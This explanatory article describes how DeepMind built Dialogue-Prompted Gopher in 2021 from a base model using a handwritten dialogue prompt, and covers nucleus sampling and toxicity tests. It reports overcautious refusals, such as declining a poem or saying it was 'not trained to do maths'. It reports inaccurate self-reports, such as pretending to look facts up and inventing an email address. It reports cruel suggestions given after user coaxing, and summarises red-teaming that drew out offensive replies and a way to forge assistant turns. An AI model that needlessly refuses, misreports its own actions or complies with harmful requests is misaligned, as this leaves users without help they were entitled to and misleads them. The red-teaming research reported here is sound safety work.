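# Dialogue-Prompted Gopher: how DeepMind turned a base language model into an assistant with a prompt in 2021

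## Gopher before the prompt

Dialogue-Prompted Gopher is a conversational AI system that researchers at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, made in 2021 from a large language model called Gopher, without training it further. They wrote a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, about 800 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and put it before a real user's first message. Gopher had been trained only to continue text, so it continued the dialogue. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) reported the result that December in a few pages of *Scaling Language Models*, a long paper about language models of different sizes. The team also measured how toxic the prompted model's replies were and asked people to compare it with a version that DeepMind had trained on dialogue, so the evidence goes beyond a few striking transcripts.

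### Predicting one token at a time

Gopher is a base model, which means that its whole training consisted of predicting the next piece of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens. Gopher's vocabulary has 32,000 of them, and on ordinary web pages a token covers a little over four characters. The model then assigns a probability to a sequence of tokens X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ by breaking it into steps:

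P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × P(X₃ | X₁, X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. If "the" has probability 0.05 as the first word, "cat" has 0.01 after "the", and "sat" has 0.1 after "the cat", then the three words together have probability 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that came next in the training text.

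A base language model like Gopher writes text one token at a time. A program runs the model on the text so far to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same opening can lead to quite different continuations. A model that takes its own output back as input is usually called autoregressive, the term the trade publication InfoQ uses in its report on Gopher.

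As early as 1948, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, fitted simple language models to tables of text statistics. Rae and colleagues reprint a sample from one that used pairs of words, which begins "the head and in frontal attack on an english writer". Each pair of neighbouring words is plausible, but the text as a whole makes no sense because the model chooses each word using only the one before it. Gopher can use up to 2,048 tokens, the length of its context window in training, or roughly 1,500 words of English.

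Once a base model is trained, only the text in that window and the settings for the random draw can change what it writes, unless someone alters the parameters.

### The model and its training text

Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, is the largest of six models that DeepMind built to study the effect of size. The others have 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion. All six are Transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models, and were trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text. Size is therefore the likely reason for any differences in their behavior, which lets DeepMind later test whether a dialogue prompt works better on a bigger model. A weakness of the design is that no model falls between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a gap of nearly forty times, so any claim about the top of the range rests on a single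 model.

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, on 4,096 of Google's specialised chips. The text came from MassiveText, a collection of 2.35 billion documents that DeepMind had assembled that year. The training tokens were 48% web pages that DeepMind gathered and filtered itself, 27% books, 10% C4 (a public collection of web text), 10% news articles, 3% computer code and 2% Wikipedia. The web pages and code date from November 2020 and the copy of Wikipedia from October, so the model has no information about anything later. Over 99% of the text is English.

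The team filtered the training data fairly lightly, removing pages that Google's SafeSearch had flagged as explicit, along with very short, very repetitive and near-duplicate pages. They kept offensive text, partly because a model needs some exposure to abuse to be useful for detecting it, and partly because such filters can remove the writing of marginalised groups. They also did not select for conversation. The web pages contain some, such as interview transcripts, and DeepMind later extracted enough of it to train a dialogue version of Gopher, but the great majority of the training text is single-author prose.

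Gopher was a very strong model by the standards of 2021. Rae and colleagues tested it on 152 tasks. Of the 124 tasks with published results from other language models, it beat the best result on 100. On a set of 57 exams in subjects from law to chemistry, Gopher averaged 60.0%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, and an estimated 89.8% for human experts.

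To score the model on multiple-choice questions, the researchers computed the probability it gave each possible answer and took the most probable one as its choice. A model can do well on such a test without composing a reply.

### "What am I thinking?"

Gopher had trouble composing replies. Rae and colleagues gave it the bare question "What am I thinking?" and sampled three continuations, none of which addresses the person asking. One reads like a diary entry by someone awake in bed at 12:37 on a Friday night, and then turns to a dream. Another resembles a blog post by someone who needs to list films to see now that the Golden Globes are over. The third continues with more questions, about where the writer is going and whether a smartphone would be good enough to play on.

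This is correct behaviour for a model that continues documents. Nothing in the input indicates that there are two parties, or that the second should answer the first. A person who opens a page with "What am I thinking?" will usually carry on in their own voice. One can picture the model's probabilities at that point as an average over all the kinds of text in which those words might appear, weighted by how common each kind is. Diaries, blogs and lists of rhetorical questions are common, while text in which an assistant explains that it cannot read minds is very rare. Rae and colleagues say much the same, that language models learn to reproduce the distribution of their training text and that conversation is a different goal. Earlier in the paper they call next-token prediction "only an approximation to any specific goal", since the model has to learn to predict all of a text, including parts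 that don't matter for that goal.

Three samples from one question illustrate the failure but don't show how often Gopher fails to answer. The question is also somewhat unfair, since even an excellent assistant could only say that it does not know. Question-and-answer sites are among the largest sources in the web portion of the training data, so Gopher would presumably have given a plain answer to a plain factual question some of the time, but a base model does not reliably tend to answer.

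### Two remedies

By 2021 there were two established ways to get a particular behaviour out of a language model. The one that took less work was to put examples of the behaviour in the context window, which left the model's parameters unchanged. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this the few-shot setting in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. The user writes a few demonstrations of a task, such as English sentences each followed by a French translation, then adds another English sentence and lets the model continue. The most likely continuation of a list of translations is another translation. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in GPT-3's context window, which, like Gopher's, was 2,048 tokens long.

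Brown and colleagues compared giving GPT-3 many demonstrations, one demonstration, and only an instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with many. The advantage of demonstrations often grew with the size of the model, which was encouraging for DeepMind because Gopher had 280 billion parameters. The method struggled on some tasks, including some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference. Brown and colleagues also left open whether the model learns something new from the demonstrations or only recognises a pattern it met in training.

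GPT-3's few-shot tests had right answers, and a list of translations makes it fairly clear what should come next. An open conversation can go in many directions, so the demonstrations in a dialogue prompt have to show how to respond more than what task to do, including when to answer, ask for clarification or decline. Rae and colleagues describe their dialogue prompt as "similar to" the few-shot method, which seems about right.

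The more conventional remedy was fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the wanted behaviour, usually thousands of them or more. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the behaviour persists without a prompt. Rae and colleagues cite two earlier chatbots that relied on training with dialogue data. One is Google's Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues describe in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). It was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation and produces a reply from up to seven previous turns. Human judges marked each reply on whether it made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The full system averaged 79% on the two measures, 23 points above the other chatbots in the comparison, while people averaged 86%. Meena was trained on conversations from the start, so it is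 not strictly a fine-tuned base model. The other predecessor is Facebook's BlenderBot, which came in sizes of 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. According to the survey *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), its main contribution was to bring high-quality dialogue data into the training of a large model.

Gopher is about thirty times the size of the largest BlenderBot and more than a hundred times the size of Meena. Rae and colleagues did not test it against either, and they note that a fair comparison would have to account for the difference in size. They tried both remedies on Gopher.

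Anthropic researchers ran a similar experiment that year. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) suggest that when there are very few examples, prompting may be different in kind from fine-tuning, and better. In their account, a prompt "imposes a prior", whereas fine-tuning changes what the model expects text in general to look like. A dozen or so sample conversations are hardly enough for fine-tuning to do that well.

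### Why DeepMind wanted a conversation

DeepMind's documentation for Gopher lists the laboratory's own researchers as the main intended users and rules out a public release. Rae and colleagues give mostly safety reasons for wanting a model that can talk.

Their argument was roughly that people want machine learning systems to do what they want, even in subtle cases. Working out what people want in those cases often takes a detailed discussion, so the machine has to be able to take part in one. It also has to be able to explain its own behaviour to people. Safety researchers had proposed schemes for more capable systems that depend even more heavily on language. In debate, for example, models argue opposing sides of a question in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, models help to break a task that is too big for a person to check into parts that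 a person can check. The argument was that none of this can work unless models can follow human discussion and reasoning.

In 2021 this programme had little experimental support, as Rae and colleagues acknowledge. They could point to a project that summarised whole books in stages with the help of human feedback, and to a simulated debate in which a question-answering model stood in for the human judge. Prompting Gopher is an easy way to find out how well a base model can carry on a discussion, but it does not test any of these schemes.

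DeepMind also used conversation to look for harms. Its public announcement of the work, *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), describes exploring the model through direct interaction as well as benchmarks. It lists failures that persisted across model sizes: repetition, stereotypes and the confident assertion of false information. Rae, Irving and Weidinger argue that documenting such failures shows how a language model could cause harm in use and where to focus on preventing it. A companion paper on the risks of language models, released the same day, lists harm from users trusting a model too much or treating it as human as one of its six risk areas. A chat format seems well suited to both producing and revealing that harm.

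The team expected to deal with many harms after the main training. Models of this size are so expensive to train that developers do it rarely, so a mistake made at that stage takes a long time to correct, whereas rewriting a prompt takes minutes. The team also thought that the right behaviour depends on the use. A dialogue agent should avoid toxic language, for example, but a translation system may have to preserve it. They added that whether a particular harm can be dealt with later is an empirical question, and any harm that can't be will remain until someone trains a new model.

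### The sequence of events

- **November and December 2020.** DeepMind completes its collection of web text and trains Gopher.
- **2021.** The team writes the dialogue prompt. In one line of it the assistant mentions that Joe Biden "was sworn in earlier this year", which fixes the year. It is also a fact that Gopher could not have picked up in training, since its text was collected before the inauguration.
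- **First days of December 2021.** Anthropic, a company founded that same year, publishes its own experiment, in which a much longer prompt turns a base model into an assistant.
- **8 December 2021.** DeepMind announces Gopher, together with the paper on risks and another on a more efficient type of model.
- **September 2022.** DeepMind publishes Sparrow, a dialogue agent that owes its behaviour to training with human feedback as well as to a prompt.

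## The dialogue prompt and the turn format

Rae and colleagues print the whole prompt, a little under 500 words, in an appendix. It starts with a five-sentence preamble, followed by 13 exchanges, each with one user message and one assistant reply. DeepMind's researchers wrote both the user messages and the assistant replies by hand.

### The preamble

The prompt's five-sentence introduction reads like a note at the top of a transcript. It introduces "a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI assistant, called Gopher" and a human called User, and says they will converse in natural language, with Gopher doing its best to answer. It adds that Gopher "was built to be respectful, polite and inclusive", knows a lot and "always tells the truth". The last sentence is "The conversation begins."

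The prompt is all description. Gopher had no training in following orders, so an order to be polite would have been just more text to continue. After a description of a polite assistant, a polite reply is a likely continuation. DeepMind used a similar opening for the 57 exams on which Gopher averaged 60%. Each test began with a line in which "a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI" answers multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by five worked questions.

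The prompt's description of Gopher is only partly accurate. "Knows a lot" is fair. "Built to be respectful" is false, since DeepMind built Gopher to predict text and deliberately left offensive writing in the training data. "Always tells the truth" is also false, and Rae and colleagues warn that the prompt does not make the model consistently reliable or factual.

The prompt reminded one outside reader of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that constrain the robots in his stories. In the blog post *A prompt to condition a Positronic Brain to follow the Three Laws*, the reader rewrote it for fun, almost line by line, for a robot named RB-74. The prompt is a weaker constraint than the laws, which are built into the robots' brains. Its preamble is 64 words at the start of a document, and the model can still write a rude or false reply after it. The rewrite does show how little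 of the prompt is particular to Gopher, since the same text introduces a different character once the names, the facts and a few questions are changed.

The preamble makes up about an eighth of the prompt's tokens, and example dialogue makes up the rest. A description can name any quality in a word or two, but "polite" doesn't specify how to word a refusal or how long a reply should be. An example shows the wording, length and tone, but only for one case. DeepMind used both description and examples, and does not report trying either alone.

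### Plain answers

Five of the 13 exchanges are ordinary questions with correct answers. The user begins with a warm-up quiz and asks who is currently president of the USA. The assistant names Joe Biden and adds that he took office earlier that year. Three exchanges later, it names Kamala Harris as vice-president. Both facts are newer than Gopher's training text. Without these lines in the prompt, Gopher would presumably have named Donald Trump as president quite often, because he held the office during the last four years the text covers.

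So a prompt can also update a model's information, but each fact uses tokens, and the update covers only the facts someone thought to include. The Biden line became false on 1 January 2022, because it says "earlier this year" and the prompt never gives the date. The examples also make the assistant seem up to date on 2021, although it has only two facts from that year. In no exchange does it explain that its information otherwise stops in November 2020.

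The remaining three plain answers concern the French Revolution, a piece of algebra and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Each gives a little more than the user asked for. When the user asks what year the revolution happened, the assistant gives the years it started and ended, ten years apart. When the user asks for y = mx + c in terms of x, the assistant adds that m must not be zero. The reply about the collider is three sentences long and includes "If I understand correctly", the only expression of doubt about a fact in the prompt, followed by a true statement. The assistant never fails to know the answer to a factual question.

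The replies in the prompt are also short, averaging about 20 words. The longest, in which the assistant explains how it works, has 40. Most replies in DeepMind's published transcripts of real conversations are one to three sentences long, so the model seems to have picked up the length along with the manner. However, the researchers chose which transcripts to publish, and brief questions tend to get brief answers anyway.

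### Declining, redirecting and asking back

In four exchanges the user does not get what he asked for. Right after the Biden answer, he asks whether Biden is a better president than "the last guy". The assistant replies, "I was trained not to have opinions on political, social, or religious issues," and offers another topic. When he then types a string of random letters, the assistant says it doesn't seem to be a word and asks him to rephrase. Later he mentions a tingling feeling in his right leg, and the assistant says that it is not a doctor and that he should ask one. Finally he asks it to guess whom he might want to marry. It agrees to guess only if he tells it more about himself, and he declines.

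Without the prompt, a base model would not necessarily respond in any of these ways. It might continue the random letters with more random letters, or follow the question about the leg with a forum post by someone who had the same trouble. The researchers wanted an assistant with "an ability to opt out of certain question types", and the obvious way to get one was to show refusals in the prompt rather than rely on the preamble's adjectives.

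A drawback is that the model may opt out too readily. Rae and colleagues print one conversation in which a user asks for a rhyming poem about AI and the assistant replies that it would prefer to sing him a song. In another, the user asks about batch normalisation, a technique for training neural networks, and presses for a deeper explanation. The assistant answers that it is a language model, not a mathematician, and was "not trained to do maths". This closely matches the wording of the prompt, where the assistant says that it is not a doctor and that its training ruled out opinions, but it contradicts the prompt's content, because the assistant has just rearranged an equation there.

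Rae and colleagues list "aversion to offensive language" among the behaviours in the prompt, but no user in the 13 exchanges is rude or asks for anything harmful, so the refusals don't show the assistant handling either case. Only the adjectives in the preamble and the phrase "if it's safe and inclusive" near the end relate to offence or harm. In a later DeepMind study, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had Gopher write half a million questions for Dialogue-Prompted Gopher and collected those that drew offensive replies. They sorted these questions into 100 clusters by similarity of wording. The questions in one cluster ask what the assistant would do if it were invisible or could act without consequences, and the assistant tended to play along.

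Perez and colleagues conclude that either the prompt or the training data needs more examples in which a speaker rejects a premise or refuses to answer. This is reasonable, but they did not test it with an amended prompt. DeepMind revised the prompt when it moved to a newer model, Chinchilla, in 2022.

### The analogy

The fifth exchange deals with bias. The user asks an "implicit association" question, "Man is to doctor as woman is to?" The assistant answers "doctor" and adds that many less sophisticated AIs would have given a biased answer, such as "nurse", and that its creators "paid special attention to avoid that".

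The published record does not support the last claim. According to DeepMind's documentation, Gopher reproduces stereotypes from its training text, associating "dietician" and "receptionist" more with women and "carpenter" and "sheriff" more with men. The paper measures such biases but does not explore ways to reduce them, so the special attention may well consist only of this one exchange.

The exchange is of limited use even as a demonstration. Trying the same analogy on Dialogue-Prompted Gopher is not a fair test, because the prompt already contains the answer. A different analogy would be fairer, and a question asked without any mention of bias would be better still.

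Perez and colleagues looked for this less obvious bias by asking the assistant the same questions about thousands of groups of people and counting the offensive replies with a classifier. The assistant spoke well of Jains, Sufi Muslims and people with strong moral values, and often spoke offensively of white men, cis white women and Caucasians. They think the prompt causes this by leading the model to favour minority groups whose values match the prompt. They suggest adding an example in which the assistant discusses a majority and a minority group with equal respect.

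The prompt could plausibly push a model in that direction, since its preamble calls the assistant inclusive and one of its exchanges makes a show of avoiding bias. But Perez and colleagues ran the questions with only one prompt, and the training text or the classifier could have the same effect. They acknowledge that classifiers of this kind are often biased themselves.

### The assistant's account of itself

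In two exchanges, the user asks the assistant about itself. When asked where it is, the assistant says it runs in a big data centre, spread over more than one machine because it is a giant language model. When asked how it works, it gives a fair summary, saying it is a large language model trained on a lot of text to predict the next word from the words before it. In the last exchange of the prompt, the user asks "So how clever are you?" and the assistant boasts that it is a genius, can do "pretty much anything" so long as it is safe and inclusive, and is especially proud of its creativity.

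The prompt's claim that Gopher is spread over several machines is true. At two bytes each, its 280 billion parameters take up about 560 gigabytes. A single core of the chips DeepMind used has about 17 gigabytes of memory, so Gopher needs at least 33 cores. The model did not write the prompt, though, and cannot check the claim because it has no access to the hardware it runs on. DeepMind gave its smaller models the same kind of dialogue test, and a model with 44 million parameters presumably began from the same prompt, which described it too as a very large model spread over several machines.

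A base model treats the true and false lines in the prompt the same way. What it writes about itself can come only from the prompt or its training text, and DeepMind collected that text before Gopher existed. A line such as "I was trained not to have opinions" usefully demonstrates how to decline a question, but it also makes up a fact about the model's training. The assistant could have declined just as well by saying that it doesn't give opinions on politics, which would have used no more tokens and would not have shown the model how to make claims about its own training.

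The model did take up the prompt's vocabulary. Perez and colleagues' list of the 100 most frequent noun phrases in the assistant's replies to their questions includes "Gopher", "my creators" and "a language model", all of which come from the prompt. Many of the questions asked about "your life" or "your opinion", which invited the assistant to talk about itself. In a transcript from Rae and colleagues, the user tells the assistant to stop pretending to be Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, and say what it is. It calls itself a giant language model, a sophisticated AI assistant and a giant brain. The first two descriptions recombine the prompt's wording, and the third is new.

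Other claims have no source in the prompt. In one transcript, the user asked about the history of Prague Castle. The assistant said it was not sure it had learned this, offered to look it up, and gave an answer after the user replied "Please do". It had no way of looking anything up, so the answer came from the model's parameters, like all its others. The assistant also invented an email address, gopher@gopher.ai, in response to a question that Perez and colleagues generated. The prompt's 13 exchanges establish a helpful character that talks freely about itself, and the model fills in the rest as the conversation requires.

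The assistant also doesn't always follow the principles the prompt gives it. Rae and colleagues mention a reply, provoked by the same automated questioning, that opened with "Ignoring your request to not discuss political, social, and religious issues" and went on to discuss them. In the prompt, the assistant avoids those subjects because of its training, but in this reply it treats avoiding them as someone's request, which it can refuse.

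The dialogue appendix reports no test of which lines matter, so the contribution of any single line is unknown. DeepMind could easily have rerun the 2,000 questions it used to measure how toxic the replies were, first without the sentence about being respectful, then without the refusals, then without the preamble. The paper suggests that the words "respectful, polite, and inclusive" may have affected the toxicity results, but without such comparisons, any link between a line of the prompt and a habit of the assistant is a guess, however closely the wording matches.

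### One turn of conversation

The prompt never changes once the researchers have written it. A simple program handles the real conversation, and for each message from the user it does the following:

1. It adds the message to the end of the text so far, after the label "User:".
2. It adds a blank line and the label "Gopher:".
3. It runs the model on the entire text, which includes the preamble, the 13 written exchanges and all the real ones up to that point, and draws the reply one token at a time.
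4. It stops when the model has written a blank line followed by "User:", or when the reply reaches a maximum length, and shows the user everything before that point.

The second step matters because a text that ends with the user's message could continue in several ways, including with more from the user. The label determines who speaks next, much as "Answer:" at the end of an exam question shows that an answer should follow.

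As step three shows, the assistant's memory of a conversation is the text itself. The model retains nothing between turns, so the program gives it the whole text each time. The assistant's earlier replies are part of that text like everything else, so a mistake in the third exchange is still part of what the model continues in the tenth.

Without the fourth step, the model would finish the assistant's answer, write the user's next question, answer that, and carry on. A base model continues the document it is given, and in this document the user speaks next. Perez and colleagues used this behavior to get friendly conversations to compare with their hostile ones. They gave Gopher the dialogue prompt and had it write both parts.

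Rae and colleagues chose this layout because Gopher "almost always continues similarly" once it has seen it. The web has plenty of text like it. When they later searched their web pages for conversations, they looked for runs of at least six paragraphs that begin alternately with two different labels, such as a name followed by a colon, and found that this reliably picked out good dialogue. The alternative would be a special marker for the end of a turn, but such a marker never occurs in ordinary text, so they would have to train a base model to write one, and the prompt was meant to avoid training.

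Plain labels have drawbacks. The model follows the format "almost always", but it might sometimes label the next speaker "Interviewer:" or "Q.", and the program would then fail to cut the text there. A user can also type a blank line, the word "Gopher:" and a made-up reply, which the model cannot tell from one the assistant wrote. Rae and colleagues discuss neither problem, and neither was urgent for a research system meant only for DeepMind's own staff.

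### Drawing the next token

The method used to pick each token greatly affects the text. DeepMind used nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced. This method drops the least likely tokens at each step and draws at random from the rest.

In symbols, let P(x) be the probability that the model gives to token x at this point in the text, and let p be a number between 0 and 1 that the user of the method fixes in advance. The nucleus V is the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Let S be their actual sum. The new probability of each token is then

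P′(x) = P(x) / S if x is in V, and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by S makes the surviving probabilities add up to 1 again. Dialogue-Prompted Gopher uses p = 0.8. Suppose the assistant's reply so far is "It's always best to ask a" and, for simplicity, only five tokens can come next.

| Next token | Model's probability | Running total | Nucleus, p = 0.8 | Nucleus, p = 0.95 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
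| doctor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| professional | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| specialist | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| friend | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| lawyer | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The program goes down the list from the top, adding up the probabilities. After two tokens the total is 0.70, which is below 0.8. The third brings it to 0.85, so the program keeps those three tokens and discards "friend" and "lawyer". It then divides the three probabilities by 0.85, which gives 0.59, 0.24 and 0.18. (These add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Finally, it draws one of the three tokens at random with those probabilities.

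The size of the nucleus changes from step to step. If "doctor" had a probability of 0.9, it would be the whole nucleus and the program would be certain to choose it. When hundreds of words would do equally well, the nucleus holds hundreds. This is the main advantage over an older method, top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, say 40, even when many more words are suitable or only one is.

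The simplest alternative is to sample from all the tokens with their probabilities unchanged. Holtzman and colleagues found that this produces incoherent text. They attribute this to the tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens, whose probabilities the model estimates least reliably and which together come up too often. In the example, the discarded tokens had a combined probability of 0.15. If every step were like that one, a 20-token reply would have only about a 4% chance (0.85 to the power of 20) of avoiding them. Even one odd token can damage the reply, because the model continues from it.

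At the other extreme, the program could look for the most probable text overall. Beam search does roughly this by keeping several promising continuations and extending each. Holtzman and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model of about 760 million parameters, and got loops, such as the name of a Mexican university repeated over and over. They found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated, which makes a loop hard to leave.

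A third possibility is to lower the temperature t, which sharpens the distribution by raising every probability to the power 1/t and rescaling. At t = 0.5, this means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, as in the last column of the table. "Doctor" rises to 0.77 and "lawyer" falls to 0.01, so the bad options become rarer but don't disappear.

Holtzman and colleagues found that nucleus sampling did best when they scored quality and variety together. They tested open-ended writing, where the model continues an opening for up to 200 tokens. They note that some kinds of dialogue fall between open-ended writing and tasks like translation, where the input largely fixes the output, so the result may not carry over to chat. Why cutting off the tail of unlikely tokens works so well remained unexplained until 2023, when Finlayson, Koller and colleagues proved in *Closing the Curious Case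 of Neural Text Degeneration* that dropping tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn could really occur in that context.

Rae and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.8, a fairly cautious value. Perez and colleagues ran the assistant at 0.8 but had the other copy of Gopher write its questions at 0.95, which they credit with a human-like balance between quality and variety. A lower p makes the assistant more predictable, which is probably desirable when it answers questions. Its replies still vary considerably by chance. The user who asked for a rhyming poem was offered a song, but in another printed transcript the identical request produced a poem of 20 lines, few of which rhyme.

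### Room for about twenty exchanges

The prompt takes about 800 of the 2,048 tokens in Gopher's context window. That leaves about 1,250 tokens, or roughly 900 words, for the real conversation.

The prompt, including its preamble, averages about 60 tokens for each of its 13 exchanges. At that rate, the remaining space holds about 20 more exchanges. Rae and colleagues say this leaves "plenty of room", and it was enough for their purposes. The longest conversation they print has eight exchanges, though they shortened some conversations. The space would not be enough for a user who pasted in a long article and asked for a summary, or who wanted answers of several paragraphs.

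Every example in the prompt therefore takes the place of roughly one exchange of real conversation, and a longer prompt also requires more computation, because the model has to process it on every turn. Anthropic used a much longer prompt that same December, containing 14 whole conversations. DeepMind could have kept only the preamble and three or four exchanges, leaving room for nearly 30 exchanges of real conversation. Without the test described earlier, it is unclear what the shorter prompt would have lost.

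The paper does not say what happens when the context window is full. The simplest policy is to drop the oldest tokens, which here are the prompt. The preamble would be gone within two exchanges of reaching the limit, and the last of the 13 examples about a dozen exchanges later. By about the thirty-third exchange, the model would be continuing only its own conversation with the user. It might still behave quite well, because it would have more than 30 recent examples of an assistant answering questions. But the user would have written half the turns, and a user who had coaxed the assistant into bad behaviour would have supplied examples of that.

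A better policy would keep the prompt and drop the oldest real exchanges. The assistant would then keep the behavior set by the prompt but lose access to the start of the conversation. The program could also have the model summarize the early part, though the summary might contain errors, or it could end the conversation.

The other solution is a longer window, which Rae and colleagues tried on ordinary documents. Gopher's predictions depend on how far back each token is, and its training included no distance greater than 2,048. When they gave it longer texts, its predictions became much worse. They then treated every token more than 2,048 places back as if it were exactly 2,048 back, and the predictions improved for scientific articles and code, with smaller gains for books.

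The trick makes all distant tokens appear equally far away, so the model can no longer tell what order they came in. In a long chat, this would affect the prompt first, because the preamble and written exchanges are the most distant text. A test on articles and code can't show whether an assistant can keep its character when the model has lost the order of the sentences that describe it.

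## Measuring toxicity with the dialogue prompt

The dialogue prompt contains no example of how to answer a rude user, but DeepMind tested that case. The team took 2,000 questions from the web, half of which a classifier had scored as toxic, and gave them to Gopher and smaller models in the same family, using the dialogue prompt. The same classifier then scored the replies. The team had also tested the models without the prompt, and the comparison is DeepMind's main numerical evidence that the prompt affects the content of the replies as well as their format.

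### Toxic openings without the prompt

The classifier was Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It scores the toxicity of a short text from 0 to 1. DeepMind adopted Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Researchers commonly treat a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

The texts came from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), which Samuel Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. It contains 100,000 openings, each the first part of a sentence from an English web page. Rae and colleagues sampled 10% of them and had every model continue each one 25 times, for up to 100 tokens, which produced 250,000 continuations per model.

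Models wrote more toxic continuations when the opening was more toxic, and the increase was steeper for larger models. The effect of size levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters, and DeepMind's next larger model, with 280 billion, behaved much like the 7.1-billion one. The continuations almost always scored lower for toxicity than the openings.

Rae and colleagues give an example in which the opening text calls a well-known American senator a racist and a sexist. Perspective scored the opening's toxicity at 0.86. The 44-million-parameter model continued with garbled campaign news that scored 0.10. The 1.4-billion-parameter model added further insults and scored 0.59, and Gopher added several more and argued for them at length. The smallest model was the least toxic because its text stopped following from the opening after a few words. Toxicity on this test therefore rises partly because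 larger models are better at predicting how text continues, and text that starts as an insult usually continues as one.

When the models generated text without a prompt, their size made almost no difference to its toxicity. Gopher's unprompted text had an average Perspective toxicity score of 0.075, slightly below the 0.098 for its training text.

The rise in toxicity with model size also depends on the measure. Besides average scores, Rae and colleagues report two standard RTP measures. The expected maximum is the highest score among a model's 25 continuations, averaged over the openings. The probability of toxicity is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or more.

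| Parameters | Expected maximum, toxic openings | Probability, toxic openings | Probability, non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 117 million | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 417 million | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 7.1 billion | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| 280 billion | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Every column rises up to about a billion parameters and then levels off or falls back, and Rae and colleagues say they see no clear trend. The probability column for toxic openings has little room to show one, because an opening counts if any of its 25 continuations is toxic. If each continuation had an 8% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation would be 1 − 0.92²⁵, or about 88%. Doubling the 8% would only raise it to 99%. So larger models are more toxic only in their average scores, and only when they receive toxic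 input.

Training text seems to affect toxicity more than model size does. DeepMind also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model only on C4, the public web text in Gopher's training mix. Its probability of toxicity was 0.87 on toxic openings and 0.37 on the others, both lower than for the regular model of that size.

### The same test as a conversation

People don't usually send an assistant half a sentence, so the team built a second set of inputs, the RTP questions. They picked RTP entries that contain a question mark and dropped whatever came after it. They then sorted the questions by Perspective score into four equal bands between 0 and 1 and took 500 from each. Each question became the user's first message after the dialogue prompt. Every model wrote 25 replies to each question, of up to 100 tokens each, for a total of 50,000 replies per model.

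With the dialogue prompt, toxicity did not rise with model size. It tended to fall slightly from 117 million parameters up, except on the most toxic group of questions. Rae and colleagues also compared prompted and unprompted models on inputs with toxicity scores above 0.66, measuring each set of models relative to its own 44-million-parameter model. Toxicity rose with size in the unprompted models but stayed near its starting level in the prompted ones.

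Their explanation is tentative. "Potentially", they write, larger models can better account for the prompt, which describes the assistant as respectful, polite and inclusive.

The relative plot supports the claim that toxicity stops growing with model size when the models are prompted, but it doesn't show that the prompt made Gopher less toxic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average score rose from 0.2 for the smallest unprompted model to 0.3 for the largest, while the prompted models scored 0.3 at every size. The plot would show one rising curve and one flat one, though Gopher would be equally toxic with and without the prompt.

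The evidence for a slight fall in toxicity is also weaker than the evidence against a rise. The 25 replies to each question all respond to the same words, so a band of 500 questions provides much less information than 12,500 separate conversations would, and a few unusual questions could change a curve's slope. The band with no fall is the most toxic one, where an instruction to be respectful is needed most.

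Another limit is that the test covers only a first message. Rae and colleagues print two conversations in which the user opens with the same question, about how to make someone's life miserable. In one, the assistant calls the question horrible and suggests friends, family or a psychologist. In the other, it asks whether the user is sure, since the idea sounds unkind. When the user replies that it is fine just this once, the assistant offers two cruel suggestions. Both first replies would probably score well on an RTP-style test. Rae and colleagues add that it is "straightforward" to get harmful statements out of the assistant.

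### Format, examples or instruction

Several things besides the prompt's wording changed between the two experiments, which weakens the explanation about respect.

| | Without the dialogue prompt | With the dialogue prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 10,000 RTP openings, which break off mid-sentence | 2,000 RTP questions, which are complete |
| Text before the input | None | A preamble and 13 courteous exchanges |
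| Next speaker | The same writer | A second speaker, labelled "Gopher:" |
| Nucleus sampling | p = 0.9 | p = 0.8 |
| Continuations per input | 25, of up to 100 tokens | 25, of up to 100 tokens |

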